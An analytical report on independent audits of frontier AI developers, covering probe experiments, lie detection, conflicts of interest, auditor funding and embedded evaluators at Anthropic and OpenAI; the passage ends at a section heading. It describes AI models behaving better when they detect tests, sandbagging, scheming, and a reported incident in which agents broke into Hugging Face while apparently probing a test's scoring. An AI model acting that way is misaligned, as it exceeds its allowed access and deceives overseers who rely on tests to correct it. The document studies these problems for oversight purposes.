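Companies are reluctant to let auditors look inside their models, because this could expose trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could access, how many of the model's responses it was given, and how large the probe was.

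In the first of three tasks, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in a model's answers, and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

The second task was to catch a dishonest company. When the auditor asked the model about one case, the company sometimes substituted the model's response to a different case. A probe given only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many it was given. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the average score by about 0.2, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is harder for a company to fake all the calculations that led to an answer than to swap one answer for another.

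The third task was to recognise lies by four language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to the layer closest to the output, it scored 0.92. With that layer and all 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Access to layers further from the output usually improved the score little.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead, and for some questions the auditor would lose nothing. The second task shows where this fails, because more answers from the company don't help an auditor determine whether the company is telling the truth.

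The researchers built the small models for the first two tasks themselves, and the lies came from an existing collection of transcripts. A better method might also do more with the same access. The experiments didn't involve decision records or interviews, so they don't show how many internal documents an auditor needs. They do suggest that a law should base an auditor's access on the question each audit has to answer.

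### When the model may know it is being tested

The probes did much worse on new types of lie. With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type they were trained on to 0.67 on new types. More training data often made them slightly worse at recognising new types, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of the old one. An auditor who relied on such a detector could give a clean report on a model that lied in a way the training data didn't cover.

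Ordinary evaluations have a similar weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together. Oversight of AI research most needs to cover these complete systems and groups of agents.

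Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which adds to the problem. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. His statement is a warning rather than a measurement, but the people who train these models are well placed to notice the problem early.

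If a model recognises a test, any resulting error would usually make it look safer than it is. The model might follow rules it would otherwise break, or hide a dangerous ability by answering badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This gives auditors another reason to trust a failed test more than a passed one. For example, a model that stays inside its test network may be unable or unwilling to escape, or it may have detected that it is being watched.

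Auditors can partly address the risk that a model behaves differently in tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 and above to use the model's internals to look for sandbagging. Auditors can also make tests more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work. The comparison could expose a model that behaves well only in tests, but a model that expects the company to log everything might behave well in both.

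Mallen is more optimistic about today's systems. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that they are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. He and Selsam could both be right, because a model with no hidden plan can still have learned that tests reward good behaviour. But Mallen's view affects how urgent the problem is. If models change their behaviour out of habit, better tests will catch much of it, but a model deliberately misleading its auditors would adapt to them too.

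### Does anyone understand the work?

An audit of logs can show that a person approved every change an AI agent made, but not that the person understood the changes. This limitation matters more as AI takes over the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper proposes that auditors question the researchers responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they can explain it.

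The auditor would pick a piece of work with a clear purpose, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. After studying the code and records, the auditor would call in the people responsible at short notice, so they had little time to prepare. The meeting would resemble an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The researchers could use software to find and display their work but could not ask an AI system for answers.

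At least one person would need to understand each important part in depth, including the design, what the code does and why the team made its main decisions. The team would also have to show that it had examined the results carefully. It would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.

A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixed certain gaps, or fail. A team that failed would have to stop developing that piece of work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the team had shown that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. The team could appeal to a review board, and managers could not punish individuals for their answers.

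Bodkin and colleagues use the same sampling formula as the log example to decide how many examinations to hold. If teams could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen examinations would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they could not explain 5%, the chance would be only about 58%. Auditors would therefore choose some cases based on warning signs, such as code that reviewers had approved unusually fast.

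The researchers looked for such signs in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to each line, but they might also comment less because the code has improved or because an AI reviewer has already found the obvious mistakes. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of frontier developers.

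A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin gives more direct evidence. Programmers who used AI while learning a new set of tools understood the tools less well than those who learned without it. However, these programmers were beginners with the tools, and an expert who delegates familiar work may lose less.

Comprehension audits are limited because a team can fully understand an experiment that is still dangerous. They would also put researchers under pressure. Even if nobody faces personal punishment, a bad answer could delay a valuable product, so managers would have an incentive to coach their staff. As AI systems improve, a company might argue that requiring humans to understand the work makes it slower without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review has not yet proved reliable enough to replace human understanding.

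No company has tried the method, and the proposal acknowledges that its grading rules are immature. It suggests starting with a pilot in which failing the audit would not stop any work. That would be a sensible way to test whether two auditors give the same team the same grade. Their grades would have to agree before anyone could fairly halt a project because of an audit.

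## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

An auditor with good access and sound methods may still write a misleading report if an honest one would lose the client. This conflict of interest arises whenever a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because the company can replace an auditor whose report it finds too harsh. Even without taking a bribe, an auditor can mislead by settling doubtful points in the client's favour or by not looking where problems are likely.

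AI evaluators rely on developers for access as well as money, which gives them a further reason to be cautious. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A non-profit that charges no fee faces the same pressure, since the company can refuse to let it test the next model.

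### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of whether a different arrangement produces more honest audits is a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

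The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred that many auditors weren't taking all the readings.

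The researchers randomly moved about half of the 473 plants to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
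- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. The repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of cases.

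The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of honest firms replacing dishonest ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

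Because the researchers introduced the four changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They think the changes reinforced one another. A plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat checks would have less effect if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

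The regulator was also willing to penalize plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of them. Making audits of AI companies more honest would probably achieve less if no authority could penalize the companies.

Repeat checks would be harder to use in AI audits. Two teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a second team could likewise rerun a test of an AI model or recount missing approvals. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether managers had put undue pressure on a safety team.

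### Credit ratings and company accounts

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid government-certified credit-rating agencies to grade them. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency wouldn't give the top grade of AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. He adds that an agency that was too strict lost business at once, while the penalty for being too lenient might take a decade to arrive and would never be large enough to threaten the agency's survival.

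Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Griffin and Tang found that, at one rating agency, the staff who monitored securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

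The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Public companies and brokers must pay the fees that fund the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, oversees it (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

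The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. However, companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. Since Enron, company auditors have therefore been strongly supervised but still have the original conflict of interest, whereas the Gujarat experiment removed much of that conflict.

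### Rules for auditors whom companies still choose

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest in AI auditing. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar people from auditing a company in which they or a close relative own shares, and would stop auditors from selling advice on fixing the problems they find. A cooling-off period could make evaluators wait, perhaps for a year, before taking a job at a company they had audited.

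These rules deal with personal ties, but they don't stop an audit firm from wanting its contract renewed. Disclosure also leaves readers to guess how far to discount a report. Readers who know that an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer will know to be careful, but they can't tell which findings the evaluator softened.

Accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that an auditor is competent, has a similar limitation. It can keep out people who don't know how to test a model. But the auditors in Gujarat were certified too, and many of them filed false readings because honest reporting would have hurt their business.

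Making auditors legally liable for careless reports would give them a reason to be strict, if the penalty were large and prompt enough. Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Many AI evaluators, by contrast, are too small to pay a large penalty. If an evaluator with $20 million in assets missed a fault that caused $1 billion in damage, it could pay at most 2% of the cost. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but insurers would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

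A body that audits the auditors comes closest to the repeat checks in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues want such a body for AI to re-examine some audits at random, along with high-consequence audits and those that prompt credible complaints. The body would accept each audit, require corrections or declare it seriously deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with repeated failures would get no new work and could lose its official status. The body would need much the same access and expertise as the auditors, including permission to see the audited company's secrets.

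### Paying from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues also propose that companies should neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. They designed their scheme for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers. A law would make companies pay into a common fund in advance. Each company's fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how often it makes major changes to them and how complex the assessment is.

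A fund administrator would collect the money, choose the verifiers and pay them. The administrator would be part of the body that decides which verifiers qualify but would be governed separately, and neither AI companies nor verifiers would help run it. A public body would approve the budget and the fees. Independent accountants would audit the fund every year, and the results would be public.

The fund would have five accounts:

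- Core verification pays for the ordinary assessments.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto this work.
- A third account funds training, shared test methods and grants that help new verifiers enter the field.
- A fourth pays for publishing combined findings.
- The last covers administration, including security, appeals and financial audits.

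Suppose a developer's AI research agent is due for an assessment. Qualified verifiers submit plans that describe the tests they would run and what they would charge. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure before comparing prices. If several good plans remain, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition judged partly on each verifier's record in quality reviews. The developer can object that the chosen verifier has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.

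The verifier receives part of its fee when it has collected the data, part when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and the rest when it submits the final assessment. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings to make these payments.

The payments reward verifiers for following an approved plan, rather than for accuracy as the Gujarat bonuses did. Accuracy would matter later, when quality reviews affected who got more work. This is a weaker incentive, but the Gujarat bonuses could be based on a second pollution reading, and many questions about an AI company have no equivalent check.

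Compulsory fees have precedents, such as those American drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the government's review of their products. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the board still needs Meta to add money. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment. A legislature would still have to ensure that companies kept contributing after a damaging report.

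Britain has a simpler arrangement for financial firms. Its Financial Conduct Authority can order a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. An AI regulator could use a similar power without waiting for a fund, and choose the reviewer itself if it distrusted the company.

If a central administrator handed out most of the work, verifiers would depend on it and might avoid offending the officials who ran it or the politicians who approved its budget. Kalkar and colleagues recognise the political risk and suggest that the body supervising verifiers might be better outside government. They also acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet.

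### A market of licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes letting AI companies choose their own regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. They think that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough, but that leaving the rules to industry would put decisions about public values in private hands. In their plan, the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could switch to another. The regulators could set requirements, monitor their clients and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines.

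For example, to reduce the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, the government would appoint an expert group to license testing companies. To get a license, a company would have to show that its methods justified high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks couldn't make the model give dangerous help. Developers would have to hire a licensed company by a set date, and the experts would keep checking the companies they had licensed. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would attract investment in better testing tools, which they doubt governments could develop.

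They also argue that private regulators need not be lenient. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, because any that missed the government's targets could lose their licences. To make that threat realistic, the government would have to keep several regulators in business, perhaps by limiting each one's share of the market.

Fathom, a non-profit co-founded by Andrew Freedman, promotes a voluntary version. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that the government would set safety standards, and licensed organisations would compete to check whether AI systems met them. Companies that opted in would gain a trusted signal and more legal clarity. Fathom's summary of an interview with Freedman and Hadfield, *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, describes liability protection for companies that comply and predicts a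 "race to the top" in safety standards.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered July's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. But Hugging Face, a victim, disclosed its own break-in first. The argument still supports outside checks, but it doesn't show that a voluntary market would provide them, since the most careless company might not opt in.

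Scholl expects competition to lower standards. Verifiers would do the minimum the government required, then compete for customers by being faster and cheaper. Buyers of AI might not object. A building's buyer wants strict fire rules because a fire could destroy their investment, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on people other than its buyer. Scholl adds that Fathom's verifiers, unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, could impose no serious penalty except dropping a client, which would lose them revenue. Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping around, but he thinks it would also remove the verifiers' incentive to invent better tests.

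Hadfield and Clark's answer works when the government can measure outcomes. If one regulator of self-driving cars is too lenient, its clients' cars will have more accidents, and officials can count them. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a lenient verifier has ten clients, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year. On average, the first disaster would take a century to occur. Officials would have to judge the verifier's methods instead, using the technical expertise that the market was supposed to supply. This makes Scholl's objection hard to answer for catastrophic risks.

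He is less convincing on random assignment. The auditors in Gujarat could not choose their plants, but they could still earn more by being accurate. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, verifiers could win work by proposing better tests to a committee on which the AI companies had no vote. Both arrangements preserve some competition without letting the audited company reward leniency.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept that markets aren't sufficient and that some tasks require government. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to get deeper changes. A company that welcomed deeper criticism could still buy more than the required audit.

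### When both sides use the same AI

Even an auditor with no financial ties to a company may share its blind spots. AI developers increasingly use AI to check their work, and auditors use it to search records. If both use models from the same family, they may miss the same faults.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the organization it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A government-appointed auditor would therefore score badly if it used a company's own model to read logs that the company could edit.

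The effect of shared blind spots can be calculated. Let *a* be the share of faults that the company's tool misses, *b* the share that the auditor's tool misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one tool says nothing about whether the other will miss too. When the two miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means that the tools always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

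*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The first term is the chance that two unrelated tools would both miss a fault, and the second adds the effect of their similarity. If each tool misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% when *r* is 0, 5.5% when *r* is 0.5, and 10% when *r* is 1, so in the last case the second check adds nothing.

A less accurate but unrelated tool can therefore make a better auditor. With *a* at 10%, an unrelated tool that missed 40% of faults would leave 4% undetected by either side, compared with 5.5% for the more accurate tool whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the company's.

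Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. If the correlation between any two auditors' misses is *r*, then *n* auditors are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite evidence that such correlations occur. In one study, the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. In an older experiment, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. These results suggest that using different models, or even human reviewers, won't remove the correlation completely, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

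It isn't yet clear how large the correlation would be in a real audit of a frontier developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent might find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but they assume some of the most important inputs rather than measuring them. Auditors could estimate the correlation by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many both tools missed.

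An auditor may also depend on others for computers, data and access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. It found that groups that designed tests but didn't control the resources for running them achieved at most partial independence. An auditor that can run tests only on the developer's servers might have to stop if the developer withdraws access.

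### A shortage of auditors

Very few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. An opinion article in The Korea Times by two founders of an AI assurance company says that large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written standard but haven't yet combined this with expertise in advanced models. Specialist laboratories can test the models, it says, but have less experience of formal audits, and many have research relationships with the developers they would examine. The founders would benefit from more demand for auditors, but others agree about the shortage. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but young, and Kalkar and colleagues found that there are no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators.

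Strict independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse in the short term. People who have worked at a frontier developer know where problems are likely to be hidden, but they may own its shares or hope to return. If only 40 people could lead a cyber audit and 25 of them had worked for or invested in the company, excluding those 25 would leave 15. An oversight body could let some of the 25 give technical advice but bar them from writing the audit's conclusions.

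Few teams have all the specialists an audit needs, so Kalkar and colleagues would allow several organisations to work together, with one responsible for the result. They would license verifiers for particular kinds of work, so that a group good at assessing classroom software couldn't automatically audit a model's hacking skills. Evaluators would take practical tests, ideally mixed into their normal work so they didn't know which cases were tests, and would renew their certificates periodically.

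Kalkar and colleagues would phase in stricter requirements as training and test methods improve. If a law required hundreds of thorough audits before enough people could do them, companies would probably get quick checklists instead. While auditors are scarce, it would make sense to send the best ones to the most dangerous work first.

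## What have outside assessors been allowed to see and publish?

The company controls what an assessor sees, no matter who chooses and pays the assessor. Until 2026, frontier developers mostly let outsiders test a nearly finished model shortly before release. A few have since let outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside the company for a period with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

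### Testing a model before release

OpenAI has had outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how testers measured GPT-5's skill at cyberattacks and looked for signs that it deceived people or evaded oversight. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

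Outsiders have sometimes reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own. For the launch of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method. It changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

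Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025, testers generally needed its written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, anything a tester produced by using them, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5. But readers could not tell whether it had refused to approve others.

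These tests also examined the model much more closely than they examined the company. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, and lists its assessments in *Scheming research*. In an entry dated 9 July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Within days, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

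Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Like METR in January 2025, Apollo warns of harm during training and internal use, and it adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the sequence of events at OpenAI fits its argument.

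### METR's first work inside the companies

METR began looking at internal use in early 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction removed a trade secret or the main evidence.

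The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR published the report in May, the same month an OpenAI team first noticed its agents exchanging messages. Assessors can't find a problem that starts after the period they assess, however much access they have.

In March, METR also tested part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks at the company and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The exercise was small, but it shows that an outsider can find faults in a company's controls fairly quickly when the company allows it.

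After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate at its offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not send questions to the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

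The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute each for eight hours a day, the three investigators would have read about 8,600 in six days, or an eighth of the total. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

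METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This may well be right, but judging motive depends on reading the agents' reasoning in context, and unreliable assistants could do the most damage at that step.

### What evaluators asked for

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The promise is vague because employees of the same company can have very different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior researchers who work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

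The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out five conditions for a credible arrangement:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree openly.
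- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and can do so only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they can rely on their funding even if they reach them.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. The company may withhold sensitive data belonging to its customers and other third parties.

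The signers included people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which have since agreed to assess one of these companies. These signers know what an assessor needs, but they also benefit from better terms.

Charnock and colleagues, whose paper appeared three days later, want continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company would have to give the assessor a specific reason for refusing any request for information. It would also have to publish its response to the assessor's recommendations and make a senior employee accountable for that response. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment.

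The paper acknowledges that assessments would have drawbacks for companies. An assessor working on site might see unrelated trade secrets, a finding of wrongdoing could lead to legal trouble, and staff would have to spend time answering questions. The paper suggests vetting assessors, supervising their work, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. These measures can discourage candour, since an engineer may say less when a supervisor from the company is in the room.

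### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic's first appointment was in tension with the Forum's condition on independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and would pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025. Accenture may have the staff and skills for the job, but a harsh report could put its larger commercial relationship with Anthropic at risk.

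On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

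Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Withholding architecture details goes beyond the Forum's exception for customer and third-party data, so even this arrangement falls slightly short of the minimum conditions.

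METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic plans a middle level, at which evaluators receive less information but can still publish without its approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

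The terms were negotiated. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. METR's reputation probably strengthened its bargaining position, and a less well-known evaluator might have had to accept the lowest level.

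*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a different approach, which Google DeepMind piloted in August. It uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of the company's private models more trustworthy. These tests could help when an evaluator wants to keep its questions from a company, but they wouldn't show an outsider how the company uses its models internally. According to the Forum's letter, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is among the executives who have called for embedded evaluators, but Google doesn't appear to have announced any of its own.

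### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also introduced rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The four organisations have different tasks and, from what they have described, very different terms.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit a task's scoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents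 in which OpenAI argues that its work is safe.

OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release.

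Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and these models matter most for the oversight of research. The committee, which has the power to act on the findings, will receive them in full.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample from versions of the model saved during training, transcripts of its work and monitoring records. It can choose what to investigate in that run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment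 of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, Mother Jones reported. METR ideally wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It has something close to that at Anthropic, so its reports on the two companies won't be directly comparable. METR might find more problems at Anthropic simply because it could look in more places.

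Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will use its software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps fix a training run is badly placed to assess it independently.

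### Apollo's four claims

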